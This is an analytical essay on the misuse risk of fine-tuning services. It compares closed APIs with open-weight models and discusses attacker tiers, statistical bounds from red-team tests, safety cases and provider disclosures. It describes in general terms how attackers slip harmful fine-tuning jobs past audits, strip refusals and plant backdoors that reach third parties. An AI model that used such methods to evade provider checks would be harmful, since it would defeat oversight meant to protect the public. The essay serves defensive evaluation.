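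Two later papers used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the models kept more of their useful knowledge. Filtering worked better in larger models, and in the largest, learning about medicine took 7,000 times as much computation as it did without filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the data and also periodically trained the model to make medical text less probable. To match an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone, though the model had only a billion parameters.

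These methods make the knowledge difficult but not impossible to restore. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more. Their attack runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. They think good data may be the bigger obstacle, and note that the harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences in the study withstood further training combined with such a prompt.

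Filtering training data is probably harder for cyberattacks than for biology, because finding software flaws takes skills similar to those used in ordinary programming. Filtering also can't affect models that are already public. An attacker can use the best unfiltered model instead of a newer filtered one, so filtering helps only with abilities that the older model lacks.

A closed provider could get more out of filtering than an open developer. It could offer fine-tuning only on a filtered version, so a malicious job that got past the audit would produce a model without the most dangerous knowledge. It could also control what the tuned model can look up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a closed model consult a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. Confining the knowledge to a small set of weights could serve the same purpose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of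 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) explains that a developer can then produce one model with that knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

### Which route is easier?

An attacker who wants a harmful model can tune a closed one on the provider's service or an open one on their own machines.

| | Closed model on the provider's service | Open-weight model on the attacker's machines |
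|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | One powerful machine for modest changes, far more for full training of the largest models |
| Skill | Preparing data that passes the checks | Running the training and the finished model |
| Records | The provider can keep the data, account details and conversations | Nobody else sees the job or its use |
| If someone discovers harm | The provider can withdraw the model and close the account | Every copy keeps working |
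| If someone finds a new attack | The provider can update its checks for all customers and re-examine old jobs | Each user decides whether to install a safer version |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users run what others have published. Skilled developers can make modest changes on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model, and a few actors have resources comparable to the model developer's. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise.

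That obstacle can disappear quickly because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one team that strips the safeguards from an open model can publish the result for ordinary users to download. If 100 groups could do this and each had a 5% chance of publishing within a year, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. People without suitable hardware could rent it, or use a company such as Crusoe that tunes open models and gives customers the weights. Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less.

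Open models are also cheap to use. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The risk of being traced should push careful criminals towards open models too. A provider may hold an identity document, payment details and a copy of the training data, whereas a person who tunes a downloaded model at home leaves no record with anyone else. Yet some serious attackers have used closed services, including those who used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets, where the company could monitor them and eventually caught them. They may have wanted the better model or the convenience, or expected to escape notice. This one case can't show how common such choices are, partly because misuse of a private copy seldom comes to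 light.

Suppose a harmful closed model is worth $10,000 to an attacker, a harmful open one is worth $6,000, and making the open one costs $1,000. The open route leaves the attacker $5,000 better off, so they will leave the API once they expect to spend more than $5,000 there. With Egler's auditor and jobs at $100 each, the provider can achieve this by making each rejection cost the attacker about $3,700. Without an open alternative, each rejection would have to cost $7,600. An open alternative therefore makes it easier to drive attackers off the API, but this attacker will still make a harmful model elsewhere, although a less useful one.

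An attacker who can't run an open model, or finds it too weak to be worth the trouble, may give up. The third premise doesn't account for such attackers. They are probably more common among casual attackers than in organised groups, but nobody has measured how common.

When safeguards drive attackers away, the provider can no longer see their activity in its logs. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of closed services as an indirect sign of how people misuse comparable open models, which nobody can monitor centrally. That works only if some attackers still use the closed service and the provider detects them.

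### Marginal risk in two cases

The dispute is ultimately about marginal risk, the risk a service adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. The idea became common in debates over releasing weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed that people should judge open models by how much they raise or lower a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. For a fine-tuning API, the comparison goes the other way:

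marginal risk = expected harm with the service − expected harm without it.

The second term includes everything attackers would do with open models, search engines and textbooks. If it is nearly as large as the first, even perfect safeguards on the service can prevent very little misuse.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of open models. An assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and protection, and gathers evidence of how much risk the release would add. The assessor then considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The same steps can apply to a fine-tuning service with little change.

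The first case is an ability that an open model already has. In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Suppose 100 people want to do this and 60 of them could manage with an open model. A closed service with no safeguards might be easier to use and raise the number to 70. Safeguards that stopped 80% of the 10 people who depend on the closed service would lower it to 62.

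Now suppose only the closed model has the ability, and only two of the 100 could succeed by other means. The unprotected service again raises the number who succeed to 70, but the same safeguards now reduce it to about 16.

| Who has the ability | Succeed without the service | Succeed with an unprotected service | Succeed with a protected service | Attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | 60 | 70 | 62 | 8 |
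| Only the closed model | 2 | 70 | about 16 | about 54 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a provider can't judge its safeguards by detection rate alone. The table leaves out how much damage each successful attack does. If the closed model made attacks much more destructive, safeguards could still be worthwhile in the first case.

The strongest closed models come closest to the second case. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. If a company let customers fine-tune those closed models, its safeguards would matter a great deal until open models caught up. Older models like GPT-4.1 are closer to the first case.

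Real estimates are much less certain than this example. Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research couldn't establish the marginal risk of open models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk they add compared with closed ones. A provider would need the same missing evidence to show that its service adds no risk.

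### Harm to people who trust the provider

The sceptic's argument assumes that the person who makes the harmful model also uses it. A backdoor harms someone else, and that person's choices matter more than the attacker's.

A firm could fine-tune a closed model to screen loan applications, plant a backdoor in it and sell the product to banks. It could build the same backdoor into an open model, but some banks may buy the product only because it runs on a well-known company's model and machines and has passed that company's safety tests. The API's marginal risk comes from buyers like these, who would trust the closed version but refuse an open one, however capable.

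Buyers of products built on closed models may also be less able to protect themselves. A bank that buys a product built on an open model can ask for the weights and have them examined for backdoors. With a closed model, only the provider has white-box access, so nobody else can check properly if the provider doesn't.

API safeguards still matter when the attacker can't choose which model to attack. A contractor who slips bad examples into an honest company's training data has to attack whichever service that company uses. Better open models don't help the company unless it switches to one. Safeguards also matter for customers who weaken a model's refusals by accident. These customers aren't looking for the easiest way to cause harm, so the existence of an easier way is no reason to leave them unprotected.

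### When every provider points to the others

Sometimes every provider can cite low marginal risk as an excuse for inaction. Suppose only two companies offer fine-tuning, and their models are equally capable. As in the second case above, two of 100 attackers succeed if neither service exists, and 70 succeed if at least one is available without safeguards. Either company can truthfully say that closing or protecting its own service would change nothing as long as the other's remained available without safeguards. Each service therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even though the two together account for 68 successful attacks.

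The calculation is correct for each company deciding alone, but it gives the wrong answer about what both should do. If both added safeguards that stopped 80% of the attackers who depend on their services, about 54 attacks would fail. Getting both to do so could take a shared standard or a law, since neither company gains any safety by acting first.

The same reasoning can fail over time. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable on its own. If each of 20 releases raised the risk by 5% over what was already available, the final risk would be about 2.7 times the original. They recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative trend as well as each new release.

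Safeguards on closed models also affect how developers judge open releases. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI assessed its open model, gpt-oss, partly by how much it added to existing technology. It compared gpt-oss with other open models and with a version of its closed model o3 without the usual refusals, which represented the most an attacker might get out of o3 by evading its safeguards. The weaker the safeguards on closed models, the easier it is to justify comparing an open model with a closed one that has its refusals removed. A developer can then release an open model on the grounds that attackers already have access to similar capabilities, and closed providers can cite that release as a reason not to improve their safeguards.

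When open models have already overtaken a closed model, there is a fair argument against expensive safeguards aimed only at misuse, because they burden honest customers while attackers can use an open model instead. The argument is weaker at the frontier, even if someone will eventually release a comparable open model, because open developers can also delay releasing their weights. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it cited the danger of misuse and gave vetted security partners access first. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Attackers who wanted the weights had to wait, and the safeguards on hosted models still made a difference during that time.

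## What level of safety could a provider honestly claim?

The claim that a fine-tuning API is safe can't be tested unless it specifies an attacker, a harm and a time limit. A provider could honestly claim that fine-tuning rarely weakens a model's safeguards by accident if it had sampled its own fine-tuning jobs and found few cases. Against skilled attackers, it can report only how hard its testers tried to get past the safeguards. Against well-funded teams and insiders, it should claim only that it can limit the damage, unless the model can't learn the dangerous ability.

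### What a testable claim contains

An assurance claim is a provider's stated conclusion about safety, with its scope, evidence and limits. A testable one has roughly this form:

against attackers of tier T, with budget B and at most k tries, the chance of obtaining ability H is below p, on evidence E, until date D.

A provider might claim, for example, that an attacker has less than a 5% chance of getting a model that answers most of a fixed list of dangerous chemistry questions if they use only published methods, spend up to $1,000 and submit up to three jobs. It would add that the claim is based on tests from September 2026 and expires at the end of December.

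Leaving out any part can make the claim misleading. If the chance of success is 5% per job and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 14% over three jobs and 40% over ten. The ability also needs a precise definition, because a model that occasionally gives a harmful reply is much less useful to an attacker than one that answers dangerous questions across a whole field. Since p is the chance for one attacker, the chance that somebody succeeds grows with the number of people who try.

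The provider should also state how many harmless fine-tuning jobs it blocks. Backdoors need a separate claim, where H is a hidden behaviour that reaches a third party.

### Four tiers of attacker

An attacker tier is a class of attackers defined by skill, money, time and access. The lowest of the four tiers here covers people who aren't attackers, because a provider has to protect them too. The limits are illustrative.

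| Tier | Who belongs to it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Careless customers | Honest customers who weaken a model by accident | Ordinary use |
| Users of published methods | People who can follow a published attack but not devise one | $1,000, one account, three jobs |
| Skilled adaptive attackers | People who can work out how the checks respond and change the attack | $30,000, ten accounts, 50 jobs |
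| Expert teams and insiders | Well-funded specialists, and staff of the provider or of a trusted customer | No fixed limit |

Published schemes divide attackers differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a novice as someone with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the field where they want to cause harm. The definition doesn't cover skill at evading safeguards, so a good programmer who knows no chemistry would be a novice in that scheme but could be a skilled adaptive attacker here. A novice could also spend their budget on a method from someone more skilled, so Clymer and colleagues let their testers buy methods on black markets.

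Tse and colleagues' tiers for open-weight models depend largely on computing power. On a fine-tuning API, the provider supplies the computing power, so the number of accounts and attempts an attacker has matters more.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the standards agency NIST, uses threat profiles instead of tiers. Each profile names an attacker, a malicious task, how the model would help and how harm would follow. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal group and a government would use it differently. A provider that uses tiers should still say which harm it has in mind. The draft doesn't cover accidents, so it has no counterpart to the careless customer.

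### What 300 failures show

Suppose a provider makes n independent attempts to get a harmful model through, and all of them fail. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

With n = 300 failed attempts, the bound is 0.99%. If the true success rate were 1%, the provider would see 300 failures in a row only 4.9% of the time. The bound is 9.5% after 30 failed attempts and 0.1% after 3,000. At the average of $120 a job in Egler's study, training the models for 300 attempts would cost $36,000, and lowering the bound tenfold would cost ten times as much.

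The attempts also have to be independent. If ten testers make 30 attempts each, but each tester keeps trying variations of one idea that either works or doesn't, the provider has tested only ten ideas, and the bound is 26%.

Even if 300 independent attacks all fail, the resulting 1% bound on the success rate applies only to attackers like those tested. Suppose the testers all used published methods, but 5% of real attackers are experts who succeed half the time. The overall success rate is then at least 2.5%, even though the test was run properly.

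Careless customers come closest to meeting these conditions, because a provider can randomly sample past fine-tuning jobs from its records and expect next month's jobs to be similar.

### Why effort isn't a probability

A success rate measured on randomly chosen attacks doesn't bound the success rate of an adaptive attacker, who can search for a design that works and then reuse it. Suppose one of 1,000 possible attack designs works, and the provider's testers try 300 picked at random. They have a 70% chance of missing the one that works. If they do, the provider could report an upper bound of about 1%, and the true rate for a random design would be only 0.1%. But an attacker who worked through the list would find the working design after about 500 tries on average. The attacker, and anyone they told, would then succeed on every try until the provider changed its checks.

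The success rate of past attempts doesn't determine an adaptive attacker's chance of success, but the provider can report how much work its testers did without success. It might write that 12 specialists spent 2,000 hours and submitted 400 jobs from ten accounts each, that they had the public documentation and saw the usual rejection messages, and that none obtained the stated ability. It should add how it paid them and how close the best attempt came. Readers can then judge whether a particular attacker is likely to try harder than the testers did.

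Anthropic's reports on its prompt classifiers come fairly close to this, because they give the testers' hours and the prize money as well as the results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing the testers' expertise, time and resources with the attacker's. If the testers have less, the provider can compensate by giving them extra access or splitting a hard task into easier pieces. If the testers work on a harmless substitute for the real task, the substitute should be at least as easy.

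### What current evidence supports for each tier

| Tier | Claim that public evidence could support | Test for a stronger claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless customers | Release tests look for weakened refusals, but the share they miss is unknown | Random past jobs, each retrained several times and tested on new requests | A new random sample with a clearly higher failure rate |
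| Users of published methods | A job-level audit can catch about half of known attacks at first try | Every published method, run as described on the current service | A published method that works more often than stated |
| Skilled adaptive attackers | No low success rate | Paid specialists with several accounts and months to work | One such person succeeding within the stated budget |
| Expert teams and insiders | The provider can withdraw a model once it finds the harm | Exercises with planted malicious jobs and staff playing insiders | A planted model that stays in use beyond the stated time |

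A provider could use its own records to estimate how often careless customers seriously weaken a model's refusals, instead of calling the rate unknown. If three of 300 randomly chosen fine-tuned models had this problem, the 95% upper limit on the true share would be about 2.6%. The sample should include only one model per customer, because a customer's fine-tuning jobs tend to resemble each other.

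One measurement per job isn't enough, however. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined whether safety results are repeatable, using 150 models tuned from two base models on two datasets. It considered the length of training, the randomness in a model's replies, and small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed. A provider that tested each job only once could mistake variation from these sources for a difference between customers, or miss a model that fails only on some runs.

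For attackers who use published methods, the provider should report its detection rate for the attack it misses most often, because these attackers can read which method works best. Even at Egler's average detection rate, an attacker has an 82% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. Live monitoring might later stop some of the models that pass, but the provider would have to measure that effect before including it in a safety claim.

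No public record seems to show skilled adaptive attackers failing against a current fine-tuning service. Published studies mostly describe successful attacks. OpenAI or Microsoft may have better private results, but customers can't rely on results they haven't seen.

A provider can't estimate the success rate of well-funded teams by sampling, because there are too few of them and they don't volunteer for tests. It can at least test whether one employee acting alone could approve a malicious job or switch off an audit. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests requiring two people for sensitive access to a model and logging what employees do with it.

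### How a safety case connects evidence to a claim

The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this definition to AI misuse and distinguishes two kinds of case. In an inability case, the provider argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the provider accepts that the model can do it and argues that the safeguards are good enough.

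A fine-tuning provider's strongest claim could be an inability case, which argues that the model can't do a dangerous task even after fine-tuning. To test this, the provider's own experts would tune the model on the relevant dangerous material with every safeguard switched off. If the tuned model still couldn't do the task, attackers of any tier wouldn't gain that ability by getting past the safeguards. Testing only the original model wouldn't be enough, because a customer might teach it what it lacks. The argument also depends on the provider's experts being at least as good at training as the attackers, and it doesn't cover backdoors, which can do harm without any unusual ability. It is most promising for the older and smaller models that providers still let customers tune.

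Clymer and colleagues work through a control case for an AI assistant that people can only prompt. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

1. The assistant can raise that risk only by helping novices along one known path.
2. The safeguards and the developer's procedures keep the risk from that path below the threshold.
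3. The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

To support the second claim, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. This produces a curve for each tester showing how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given time. When the developer would have banned a tester's account, it tells the tester but leaves the account open so that the search isn't interrupted. It then adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new account.

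The developer then estimates how much the delay reduces risk. Let Q be the number of harmful requests per day that someone would make to an unprotected assistant, and let E(r) be the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If p_before(t) and p_after(t) are the chances of success after time t without and with safeguards, then

p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q).

Suppose an attack takes 60 requests and an attacker makes three a day. The attack takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if evading them adds 40 days. Suppose also that ten people a year try, that everyone who completes the requests succeeds, and that half would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60. The safeguards then cut expected successes from five a year to one. Clymer and colleagues multiply the number of successes by the expected damage from each, then subtract the risk that would exist without the assistant.

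Safeguards can also fail suddenly, so the developer keeps testing and promises to correct the deployment within a month if the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold. In one simulation, the safeguards collapsed completely and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was soon enough. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily and describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They also say that this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

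### Where that case breaks for fine-tuning

Several parts of the example would fail on a fine-tuning service, which shows what a provider would have to add.

Clymer and colleagues argue that safeguards will stay in place because no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. But removing safeguards is often the goal of an attack on a fine-tuning API. The provider's safety case should therefore rely only on safeguards outside the tuned model, such as upload screens, audits, live filters and account bans, which a customer can try to evade but can't retrain. It shouldn't rely on refusals, because they are in the weights and a customer's data can change them. Activation probes are somewhere in between, because training changes the activations they read.

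The example also leaves out data poisoning, on the grounds that nobody able to poison the model would want to help novices. That may be reasonable when the developer controls the training data, but a fine-tuning customer writes their own. Without evidence that its audit finds hidden behaviour, the provider would have to exclude backdoors from its safety claim.

The cost curve changes shape too. A person who can only prompt a model may have to get around its safeguards again for each request. In the example above, evasion took 40 days for 60 requests, so at the same rate 600 requests would take 400 days. A fine-tuning attacker might spend 10 days getting a harmful model through and then use it freely:

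E(r) = F, where F is the time needed to get one model accepted.

With F = 10 days, 60 requests take 30 days instead of 20, and 600 take 210 instead of 200. The safeguards hardly delay a long project unless live monitoring finds the model. If the provider detected and withdrew the model after every 60 requests, the attacker would face the 10-day delay ten times, and 600 requests would take 300 days. A control case for fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on what happens after the model is accepted.

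Finally, the example covers only novices who follow one path to harm. A provider that serves the public would need a separate argument for skilled attackers, and another for risks to third parties who rely on a customer's model. One such risk is a backdoor. To assess it, testers would have to act as dishonest customers and try to plant a backdoor that passed every check. The provider would learn little about that risk from measuring how long an attacker needs to collect harmful answers.

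### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps, on which Clymer and colleagues based their example. A fine-tuning provider could follow them like this:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and who they must stop, including any assumptions. "Customers may not train harmful models" is a rule for customers. "A user of published methods can't obtain ability H in three jobs" is a requirement for the provider.
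2. List the safeguards. Identity checks limit who gets access, audits and filters stop harmful behaviour, and maintenance such as retesting keeps both effective.
3. Gather evidence, with outsiders either producing it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular retests, since new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

The institute said it expected to update its principles as the field advanced, but it doesn't seem to have published a revision. The example safety case is the more detailed follow-up.

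The American draft is broader and voluntary, and it warns that following it can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a model. It suggests that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate and the risk the deployment may actually pose, and a larger one when the risk is more severe or less certain. It also tells developers to consider when fine-tuning through an API is appropriate, since customers may train a model on dangerous material or reduce its refusals. An earlier draft, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes in its commentary, said more strongly that such fine-tuning "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking".

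NIST took comments on the second draft of its guidelines on managing misuse risk until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the draft as "in consultation" and records nothing after that date. No final version seems to have followed, so a provider that claims to follow this guidance is following a draft.

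### What providers have actually said

OpenAI and Microsoft publish descriptions of their checks, which are useful but fall well short of a testable claim about attackers.

| Part of the claim | OpenAI's fine-tuning guides | Microsoft's fine-tuning guides |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 13 categories of harmful reply | Violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm |
| Attacker, budget and tries | Not stated | Not stated |
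| Chance that an attack succeeds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evidence | A description of the tests | A description of the tests |
| Expiry date | None | None |

OpenAI says in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. This is a claim about procedure. An outsider could refute it by finding a model that OpenAI had never tested, but it would still be true if the tests missed every backdoor. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations to make sure a tuned model suits their purpose. This is sensible for honest customers, but a malicious customer won't report a problem.

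The same page describes stronger measures for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk and warns organisations that repeatedly reach high risk levels. If the requests continue, it cuts off access to GPT-5, usually after seven days. It says the criteria may change. These measures may not cover tuned models, because OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning offers only older models.

Microsoft also describes its data screening and release tests, but a customer who reads that a model passed still doesn't know how often a harmful model would pass the same tests.

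Companies have said more about danger levels in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying its models were close to its "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic as saying its next model might well need stronger safeguards. Both statements are about the companies' own models. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) argued that letting customers tune a model is "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards built into it, so a claim about the original model doesn't carry over to tuned versions.

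Based on the evidence it has published, OpenAI could honestly say something like this: "We test every tuned model in 13 categories and block those that fail. The tests can miss behaviour that appears only under special conditions. We make no claim about how often a skilled attacker could get past them." It could make a stronger claim if it published the results of adaptive tests.

### Disclosure and outside testing

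To judge a safety claim, outsiders need to know the number of testers and their skills, hours, access and results. They also need the false positive rate and a list of the attacks tested. An attacker learns little from most of this, but exact thresholds, test questions and the details of a working attack would help someone prepare a fine-tuning job that passes the provider's checks. The UK AI Security Institute suggests giving the full justification to trusted third parties and publishing a version with sensitive parts removed.

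A provider has an interest in finding that its own service is safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) therefore urged the American institute to encourage developers to consult independent experts when deciding which attackers to consider, as well as when testing. If outsiders join only for the testing, the provider has already chosen which attackers the tests will cover.

Outside testers also need permission to behave like attackers. The American draft recommends waiving terms of service for testers and promising not to sue good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts.

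An outside test doesn't certify that a model is safe. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the UK institute didn't intend its evaluations to label models "safe" or "unsafe", and that it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the results.

### When a claim should expire

A safety claim should have an expiry date because attackers keep looking for new methods after the tests end. If methods that defeat a service appeared at random, once a year on average, the chance of at least one appearing would be 8% within a month, 22% within three months and 63% within a year. To keep that chance below 10%, a provider would have to renew its claim about every five weeks. Nobody knows the true rate for fine-tuning services, and it probably changes with the number of people trying to break them.

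A claim should end early, and the provider should retest, if the provider changes the base model, the training method or a safety check, or if anyone publishes a relevant attack. Results can change even when the customer changes nothing, as they did for the customer on OpenAI's forum whose dataset passed and later failed. The provider should also decide what happens to models it accepted under the old claim. It can audit them again when it learns of a new attack.

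### Do tiers invite convenient assumptions?

A provider that sorts attackers into tiers could make a weak service look strong by assuming that nearly all of them belong to the tiers it can stop. Suppose 1,000 people a year attack a service, and that users of published methods succeed 0.5% of the time and skilled attackers 50%. If 1% of the attackers are skilled, the provider should expect about 10 successes. If 5% are skilled, it should expect about 30. The safeguards are the same in both cases, and the provider has little evidence about which share is right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that threat modelling is still too uncertain for developers to follow the US AISI's guidance with confidence.

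Unskilled attackers can also use methods that skilled attackers develop. If one of the ten skilled attackers published a method that worked half the time, the other 990 could use it, and the expected number of successes would rise from 10 to about 500. A low success rate among unskilled attackers therefore depends partly on skilled attackers not sharing their methods.

A provider can reduce this problem by showing the result for a range of assumptions based on real incidents and outside experts instead of its own guess. It should also report on every tier, including those for which it can offer no reassurance. Assuming the worst throughout wouldn't solve the problem. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. A provider that assumed every customer was an expert attacker would have to close the service to everyone,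 including customers who only want to sort documents with an older model that has no dangerous abilities.
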